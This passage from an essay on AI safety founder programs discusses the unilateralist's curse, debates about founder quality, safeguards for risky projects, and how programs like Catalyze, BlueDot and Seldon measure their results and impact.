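| The ten average their estimates | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% |

Giving every reviewer a veto stops nearly all harmful projects but also more than half of the good ones. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because one overly pessimistic person can block a good project. Taking a vote or averaging the reviewers' judgments avoids both problems.

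Real groups will do worse than this, because their members make some of the same mistakes. If half the variance in everyone's errors came from a shared source, such as the same advisers, the average would favor the harmful project about 9% of the time. Shared errors would also lower the chance that someone starts it alone, but only to about 54%.

A vote among a program's participants also probably leaves out people who thought an idea was harmful, since they would not have applied to work on it. Bostrom and colleagues raise the same concern about votes limited to those able to act. A program should therefore look for people who considered the idea and decided against it.

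Founders who cannot consult anyone can at least require a higher estimate of a project's value before they act. In one of the paper's examples, where projects are as likely to be good as bad, two people deciding separately should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. In practice, a founder who sees that several capable people have passed over an idea should find out why before assuming that they missed it.

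The paper concedes that history does not clearly support more conformity, since mavericks have often been right. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers even though most colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on that concession. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that informal discussions wrongly treat the curse as a problem for everyone, regardless of how they reason.

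The simple model leaves out that most AI safety organizations also need a funder's agreement before they can do much. The curse applies best to actions that one small team can take with little money and cannot undo, such as publishing a dangerous technique. It may become more relevant to funding as new donors arrive, because a founder turned down by one can ask another. If five funders judged the harmful project separately, with errors like those above, there would be a 58% chance that at least one would approve it.

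### Kidd and Habryka on quality and harm

Ryan Kidd and Oliver Habryka disagreed about whether encouraging many more founders would lower the quality of the field. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd said he did not really understand this concern. He argued that funders and later-stage programs could keep their standards high, forums could moderate poor posts, and funders could make fewer grants as a last resort to slow growth. He expected a larger field to achieve more in total even if the average researcher was weaker. For example, if a field grew from 100 people to 200 and average productivity fell by 30%, total output would still rise by 40%, provided that the newcomers did not mislead or hold back the others.

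Habryka thought that filtering would not work so easily. People who feel they deserve a place may resent being turned away, and some will learn to imitate good applicants or try to weaken the standards that exclude them. Habryka compared this to a market for lemons, in which buyers who cannot tell good used cars from bad ones offer less for every car, so owners of good cars stop selling. Habryka also compared it to elite universities, which face pressure to lower admission standards and inflate grades.

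Kidd replied that MATS had raised its standard with every program for four years and that he felt little pressure from rejected applicants. He acknowledged that he might be naive, or that the pressure might come later. The program's falling acceptance rate does not show who is right, because the rate would also fall if Habryka is correct, as prestige attracts more people who want to look suitable.

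They also disagreed about how often founders do harm. Kidd counted two harmful companies, Mechanize and Calaveras, against about 150 helpful organizations. That count depends heavily on which organizations are included. One reply to his post suggested that the central examples of AI safety founders were the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. Organizations also differ enormously in their effects. By Kidd's count, the two harmful companies would cancel out the good done by the rest if each did 75 times as much harm as a typical safety organization did good.

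Another commenter argued that safety founders should be risk-averse. Startup investors like risky founders because an investor's gains have no limit, while their losses are limited to what they invest. Suppose a venture is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 10 units of harm. An investor who gained 10 units if it went well and lost 1 if it went badly would make 4.5 on average, and would want many such ventures. For everyone else the average is zero, so funding more of them does no good on average.

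Kidd answered that a small organization would struggle to do much harm when so many people and companies are already pushing AI forward. He made exceptions for a new frontier AI company, a toxic advocacy group and perhaps Mechanize and Calaveras. This is a reasonable argument about ordinary software startups, but a startup that cannot speed up a crowded industry much may also struggle to make it much safer. The argument applies less to organizations doing work that nobody else does, which can do more good or more harm.

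Several kinds of evidence would help to decide the dispute:

- **Ratings by the same mentors over several years.** Habryka suspected that average ratings at MATS had risen because newer mentors mainly wanted machine learning skill. Following individual mentors, and asking them to rate strategic understanding separately, would test that.
- **A list of everything that participants later founded**, including closed companies and those that left AI safety. This would test Habryka's prediction, made in November 2025, of many more companies like Mechanize. Deeptune and Fleet show that the business has grown, but there is no sign that either came from AI safety.
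- **An outside judgement of the organizations themselves.** Kidd was especially excited about several that Halcyon Futures had helped to launch, including Goodfire, Transluce and Lucid Computing. Habryka was much more pessimistic and offered to bet on how they would turn out after five years, with a small panel of trusted outsiders deciding who was right.

Until someone collects this evidence, a program can encourage many people to explore ideas while being much stricter about ideas that could do serious harm. It doesn't have to decide whether the average founder does more good than harm.

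### Safeguards in order of use

**Screening questions** are the cheapest safeguard, and they work best when the program asks about the applicant's particular project:

- Who has considered this idea and decided against it, and what were their reasons?
- How could a developer use your work to make a model more capable?
- What might a customer or official wrongly conclude from your results?
- Who will take over the work you are leaving?
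- How much of your own money are you prepared to lose?

An applicant who sees no possible harm in their project has probably not looked carefully. But many projects carry little risk, and programs should not reward applicants for inventing dangers.

Projects that could do serious harm should next go through **outside review**. Three to five reviewers should write down their judgements separately before they discuss the project, so that the first confident speaker does not influence everyone else. At least one should have turned down a similar idea, and they should not all take advice from the same people. The program can follow the majority in most cases. A veto makes sense only for a few dangers agreed in advance, such as publishing instructions for an attack, because the harm may be impossible to reverse.

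**Funding in stages** limits how far a bad project can get before anyone reconsiders it. The program might first pay for interviews and a private prototype, then pay for a public launch only after another review. Each stage has to last long enough for founders to do some work, since Mehta found that too little money can do no more than keep a founder trying. A first payment might cover six months of work, with a decision about further funding after four, so that founders who are turned down have two months to make other plans.

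**Charter terms** matter when an organization takes investment or hires people who did not choose its original purpose. A company's rules could require an independent director's consent before it changes that purpose, and its contracts could let it publish unfavorable test results. Terms that apply only to a sale of the company would miss a deal like Google's with Mechanize, which involved a license and new jobs for the staff. The terms should also cover licenses for the main technology, although they cannot stop people from resigning.

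**Conditions for closing** should be written down before the main grant arrives, like the warning signs for the incident reporting service, along with the name of the person who will decide whether they have been met. The budget should also include money for closing, because otherwise staff who depend on their next salary will find reasons to continue. For the two founders in the earlier $720,000 example, three months' pay would cost $60,000. Setting that aside would shorten their eighteen months by about six weeks, but they could then close the organization without immediately needing new jobs.

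## Measuring what the programs have achieved

Founder programs can write down in advance what success would look like, as they ask founders to do. Catalyze did this in 2023, when it published six targets for its first incubator.

| Target before the pilot | What Catalyze later reported |
|---|---|
| At least eight researchers and eight entrepreneurs take part | Sixteen founders in eleven organizations; no split by type |
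| At least 30% of the organizations each raise over $1 million within a year | First sums for three of them, from $15,000 to about $190,000 |
| Good research within two years, such as four papers at leading machine learning conferences | No figure; the two years end in early 2027 |
| Over 80% of graduates would recommend the program | No figure, though 85% rated the London phase at least three times as valuable as their alternative |
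| Three in five participants still work with a co-founder met there, four months on | No figure |
| Participants each make about 20 contacts they could ask for a favor | No figure |

The pilot had over 200 applicants. By 2026 Catalyze's total had grown from eleven organizations to about fifteen, most with six- or seven-figure funding. That range runs from $100,000 to almost $10 million, so it doesn't show how many passed $1 million.

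Catalyze set these targets for a program with a $635,000 budget but raised much less, so missing some of them would be understandable. The funding target was also a poor match for what the organizations were seeking. To meet it, four of the eleven would have had to raise over $1 million, but only TamperSec was looking for that much in early 2025. Netholabs did not name a sum, and the other nine wanted $700,000 or less.

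The co-founder target would have been easy to check. Nine of the sixteen founders were in teams when Catalyze Impact introduced them, and the number rose to eleven (69%) after Ronak Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau teamed up. However, some teams may have formed before the program, and the figure leaves out participants who finished without an organization. The target's four-month period was also short. Mehta and Thibodeau would have met it, even though they separated in October 2025.

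Catalyze has described its best-known result in two ways. In its final report on the pilot, it stated that the program had sped up participants' "founding journey" by about eleven months on average. In a September 2025 job advertisement, it stated that the program had either enabled participants to found their organization or accelerated their progress by that much. Under the second wording, the average might leave out participants who would not have founded an organization without the program. Catalyze could settle this by publishing how many participants gave each answer.

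### What became of the first eleven

Each organization told potential donors what it hoped to do next. These goals are useful for judging progress because the founders chose them before they knew the results. A dash in the last column means only that Catalyze's final report gives no result for that organization, which may still be doing well.

| Organization and purpose | Wanted in early 2025 | Next goal | Later results |
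|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser Human: stress-test safeguards for AI | $400,000 | A repeatable method for modelling threats from AI agents | $15,000 from Catalyze's donors; tests of safeguards against blackmail |
| Lyra Research: automate safety research | $100,000 | Use hundreds of agents on harder problems within three months | Became part of Coordinal Research, which closed in spring 2026 |
| Thibodeau's company: tools to automate safety research | $400,000 | Trials with safety researchers | Became part of Coordinal |
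| Luthien: put AI control into practice | $500,000 | A control system ready for companies to use | About $200,000; a free control platform; founder has moved on |
| TamperSec: detect tampering with AI hardware | Up to $1.5 million | A product on the market in 2025 | Venture funding by November 2025 |
| AI Leadership Collective: help AI company staff improve safety practices | $264,000 | A first fellowship for 25 people | One co-founder moved to a communications project, which has seed funding |
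| Netholabs: record mouse brains as a step towards emulation | Investors; no sum given | First datasets and a third animal research facility | – |
| More Light: protect whistleblowers | About $700,000 | A wider network of legal and security experts | – |
| Live Theory: research methods that AI adapts to each context | $100,000–500,000 | Experiments with interface design | – |
| Anchor Research: test agents over days or weeks | $50,000–200,000 | Measure more kinds of change in behavior | – |
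| Aintelope: test whether brain-like mechanisms make AI safer | 475,000 | Two or three papers by the end of 2025 | – |

The ten that named a sum wanted roughly $4.5 million to $5 million in total. The three organizations that Catalyze highlighted in its final report had raised about $315,000 between them.

It can be hard to say what became of an organization, as Luthien's history shows. Its founder, Jai Dhyani, had no idea how to build a company or nonprofit when the program started, but within three months of the program's end he had over a year's funding. Luthien aimed to test AI control on everyday problems, such as coding assistants that occasionally misbehave, and learn what goes wrong before the stakes are high. It explained in *Luthien is transitioning to a public benefit corporation* that it was giving up its nonprofit form partly because Seldon Lab's second batch, which ran from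 January to April 2026, required a for-profit. It was also still waiting for the US tax authority to decide whether donations would be tax-deductible.

By the summer Dhyani was running Separatrix, which began with about $30,000 left over from Luthien. Separatrix's *Creating conditions for cooperative strategies to dominate adversarial ones among near-future AIs* describes research into whether AI systems will cooperate more with people who have never deceived them. One project is to design tests that do not trick a model into thinking a simulation is real. Dhyani's experience at Luthien inspired much of the plan, and Dhyani has written a post-mortem of that organization.

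Luthien counts as a failure if the measure is whether the organization survived, but as a success if it is whether Catalyze helped a capable person start working on AI safety full-time and stay in the field. Luthien's second goal was to give Seattle a safety organization, and Separatrix now works there under a local nonprofit. A program should report both measures and choose its main one before it knows the results.

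Catalyze reported that Coordinal had secured $110,000 through members of Catalyze's donor network, but according to Mehta, Coordinal's main funder had first turned both founders down at Catalyze's pitches. The program probably deserves some credit for the first meeting, but a table of money raised can't show how much.

At least two organizations in the cohort were probably under way before Catalyze's pilot began in November 2024. TamperSec's founder had been working on it full-time since September, with help from three other organizations. Netholabs was planning its third animal research facility soon after the program, so it was hardly new. Catalyze may have helped both organizations, but it did not create them.

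### BlueDot and Seldon

BlueDot reports that 50 people have taken part in its Incubator Week and that they have raised more than $10 million from outside funders. That is an average of $200,000 each, but one or two large rounds could account for most of it. BlueDot lists what some of them work on:

- testing whether leading AI models seek power or resist being shut down
- overseeing AI systems that are more capable than their overseers
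- finding safety failures that appear when AI agents interact
- protecting models against poisoned training data
- tracking undeclared computing power to support an AI treaty

These subjects are all closely related to AI safety, which is a good sign for a program that takes people without an idea. BlueDot has also placed some participants in jobs at safety organizations. But it doesn't say how many new organizations participants started, how many are still running, or how the $10 million is divided among them. The program lasts only a week, so most of what happened afterwards must have depended on other things.

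Seldon Labs' first batch included Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs. Seldon reports that the batch raised over $10 million and won contracts with Anthropic and xAI. The contracts suggest that leading AI companies found the work useful enough to pay for.

When a commenter asked what difference the Seldon accelerator had made, its co-founder Esben Kran said it was responsible for at least $565,000 of investment that the companies would not otherwise have received. He also credited it with a successful funding round at Workshop Labs, and with keeping out an investor who he thought might have had a 40% chance of wrecking one company's mission within two years. He said Seldon had less influence on strategy, because the founders already had strong and mostly good opinions.

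The $565,000 is less than 6% of the $10 million. Workshop Labs' round would raise that share, but Seldon has not said by how much. Even so, Kran's answer implies that the companies would have raised much of the money anyway, though he had good reason to credit his own program.

Andon Labs went through Y Combinator before Seldon. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* lists the company in the winter 2024 batch, about a year before Seldon's first batch. Like TamperSec and Luthien, it therefore belongs to two programs' results but should count only once in a total.

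It is too early to judge Seldon's second batch. Seldon Lab says the batch's work ranged from cyber defense for critical infrastructure to new methods of AI control.

### Why money raised is a weak measure

Programs report how much money their organizations have raised because the figure is easy to count and available early. It is some evidence of quality, since a funder has looked at the plan and decided to pay for it. But funding is an input, and two organizations that do equal good may need very different amounts. A policy group can do excellent work on $200,000 a year, while a research group can spend that much on computing in a few months and learn nothing important.

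The amount graduates raise also depends on the year. Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety is on course to be about six times as high in 2026 as in 2024. A program could get slightly worse each year and still report that each new cohort raised more money. To correct for this, it could compare its graduates' fundraising with that of other new organizations seeking money at the same time.

Programs also differ in which funding they count. BlueDot's figure excludes its own grants, whereas all three sums in Catalyze's report came through the donor network Catalyze had set up. A grant from a program's own donors partly reflects their trust in the program. A second grant is better evidence, particularly if it comes from an unconnected funder who has seen a year of the organization's work.

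Sources can report different funding totals even for a single organization. Catalyze credited Luthien with nearly $190,000. Luthien itself reported about $200,000, including $150,000 from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and $30,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Dhyani's transaction record on the funding platform Manifund shows $170,470. These figures mostly describe the same money, so adding them up would give an inflated total of over $550,000.

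Programs could learn more by finding out whether anyone uses the work of the organizations they support. If Andon Labs sells a test to an AI company, the sale matters much more when the company delays a release or fixes a fault because of the result, so the program should ask the company for an example. For policy groups, the equivalent evidence is an official who can identify a sentence in a rule that came from the group's work. Some of these decisions are confidential, but an outside reviewer could confirm them without publishing the details.

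Research groups should show that other people build on their results. Four conference papers, as in Catalyze's target, would show that reviewers found the work sound. Stronger evidence would be that another team, especially one with no connection to the founders, had repeated an experiment or used the code. For Luthien's free platform, the useful measure is how many companies run it regularly, since many people download free software once and forget about it.

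Training staff is also a benefit, even when the organization doesn't last. A program could check after two years where its founders and their first employees work and what skills they have gained. Mehta, for example, learned to build and run a large research system and has since done contract work on similar tools. The program should not take credit for skills people would have learned in any demanding job.

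Results should also include honest closures. When Coordinal closed, it published an account of what it had spent, what it had built, which demonstration had failed and why its last funder said no. A founder with a similar idea can save months by reading it. Programs could report how many of their organizations have closed, how long each took to decide to close, and whether it published its reasons. If a program reports no closures after several cohorts, it has either been very lucky or is keeping organizations open too long.

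### What better studies have found elsewhere

No AI safety program has published a comparison of its participants with similar people who did not take part. Economists have made such comparisons for ordinary startup programs, and the results are mixed.

*The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (González-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2018) examines Start-Up Chile, a government program that gave founders about $40,000 and a workspace without taking shares. Judges scored the applicants, and only those above a cut-off got in. The researchers compared startups just above the cut-off with those just below it, reasoning that such a small difference in score is mostly luck. They found no evidence that the money and workspace helped on their own.

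Some participants also won a place in a smaller group that received regular coaching and had to explain their progress to staff and peers. A similar comparison found that startups just above the cutoff for this group did significantly better than those just below it, notably in raising money. The coaching may have taught founders something, or the pressure to report progress may have kept them focused. Founders could also tell investors they had been chosen, and the effect of that honor is hard to separate from the effect of the teaching. We can also learn little from this method about the strongest applicants, who were far above the cutoff.

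*Do Accelerators Work? If So, How?* (Hallen, Cohen and Bingham, 2020) compared startups that went through several leading US accelerators with others that almost got in. Some of the accelerators helped, and the researchers thought this was mainly because founders learned from many mentors, customers and peers in a short time. They found less evidence that the accelerator's reputation was what helped. But the accelerators may have rejected the other startups at the last stage because of weaknesses that the data do not record.

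In *How Do Accelerators Impact the Performance of High-Technology Ventures?*, Sandy Yu (2020) matched about 900 companies that had attended an accelerator with similar companies that had not. The accelerator companies raised less money and closed sooner and more often. Yu argues that accelerators help founders find out earlier whether an idea is any good, so less money goes into bad ones. Weaker companies may also be more likely to join an accelerator, and matching cannot fully rule that out. If Yu is right, though, a program could score poorly on money raised and survival because it helped founders recognize bad ideas sooner.

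The strongest design is a lottery. In *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (2017), David McKenzie studied the same Nigerian competition that he and Sansone later used to test judges' predictions. The competition drew some winners at random from the semi-finalists, who had all taken a short training course, so the lottery tested the effect of the grants, which were about $50,000 each. Among people who had applied with a new business, winners were 37 percentage points more likely than non-winners to be running a business three years later. Winners were also over 20 points more likely to have a firm with at least ten workers.

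About half of the new applicants who lost the draw were running a business anyway. An organizer who looked only at the winners would have credited the grants with all of their businesses.

The grant money mattered in Nigeria but apparently not in Chile, perhaps because capital was harder to get in Nigeria and the grant bought more there. AI safety founders who cannot pay rent while they wait for a funder may be more like the Nigerian founders, while those with savings or a rich network may be more like the Chilean ones. All four studies measured outcomes such as funding, employment and survival, so programs can learn something from them about how to get organizations started, but nothing about whether those organizations make AI safer.

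### Estimating the difference a program made

A program without a comparison group can still state its assumptions and work out what they imply. The following estimate is for a cohort of eleven organizations, the size of Catalyze's pilot. The only measured number is the eleven months that Catalyze's participants reported.

- **Useful organizations:** four of the eleven are doing useful work after two years.
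- **Would have started anyway:** half, among the four useful ones and the other seven alike.
- **Length of useful work:** three years for each useful organization that would not have existed otherwise.
- **Time gained:** eleven months for each useful one that would have started anyway. This assumes an early start adds work instead of just moving it forward.
- **Founders' other options:** in other jobs, the founders would have done a quarter as much good per year as a useful organization does.
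- **Cost of failure:** each of the other seven takes up one year of its founders' time.

The program gets full credit for two useful organizations, which do a total of six years of work. The other two gain eleven months each, or 1.8 years together. The total is 7.8 organization-years, where an organization-year is one year of useful work by one organization.

Subtracting a quarter for the good the founders would have done elsewhere leaves 5.9 organization-years. Of the seven organizations that came to nothing, an average of 3.5 would not have started without the program, and the founders of each lost a year worth a quarter of an organization-year. Subtracting another 0.9 for those lost years leaves a net contribution of about 5.0 organization-years. If the program had cost the $635,000 in Catalyze's original plan, each organization-year would have cost about $127,000, on top of what the organizations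 themselves spent.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption | Pessimistic value | Result | Optimistic value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful organizations (4) | 1 | 0.2 | 7 | 9.8 |
| Value of founders' other work (25%) | 75% | −0.7 | 0% | 7.8 |
| Years of useful work (3) | 1 | 2.0 | 5 | 8.0 |
| Would have started anyway (50%) | 90% | 3.2 | 10% | 6.8 |
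| Time gained (11 months) | None | 3.6 | 18 months | 5.9 |

Over these ranges, the number of useful organizations matters most, followed closely by what the founders would have done instead. The time gained, the result Catalyze has advertised most, matters least. Other ranges would change the order somewhat, but only a very large speed-up would make up for a cohort with just one useful organization.

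The share of organizations that would have started anyway has a fairly small effect on the result, because the calculation still credits the program with helping them start sooner. Assuming a share of 70%, close to what founders in Ambitious Impact's program for companies estimated for themselves, lowers the result from 5.0 to 4.1.

If everything else in the estimate stays the same, the program does no net good when the founders' other work would be worth about 70% as much as running a useful organization, and does net harm above that level. The founders' other work is unlikely to be worth that much if they cannot find a job in AI safety, but it quite possibly is for a senior researcher who already leads a good team. A program that attracts more impressive founders therefore has to achieve more to justify taking them.

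The estimate treats all useful organizations as equally valuable, which is probably its worst simplification. If one of the four does ten times as much good as each of the others, it accounts for 77% of the cohort's value, and the program's impact depends mostly on whether that organization would have started anyway. If it was already under way when the program began, as TamperSec was, the program deserves little of the credit for most of what its cohort achieved.

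Programs could replace several of these guesses with data at little cost. On the application form, they could ask applicants what they will do if rejected, before anyone has a reason to flatter the program. They could then contact accepted and rejected applicants after one, two and three years. An outside panel could judge which organizations are useful without knowing which program, if any, each one attended.

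Programs could also use a lottery. Most have a few applicants they are sure about and a larger group they can hardly tell apart. A program with six places left and twelve roughly equal candidates could draw names, and offer the others a place in a later round once the comparison is over. Six people in each group would be too few to draw conclusions from, but if five programs did this for four rounds, there would be 120 in each group. That would give about a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in the share who start an organization.
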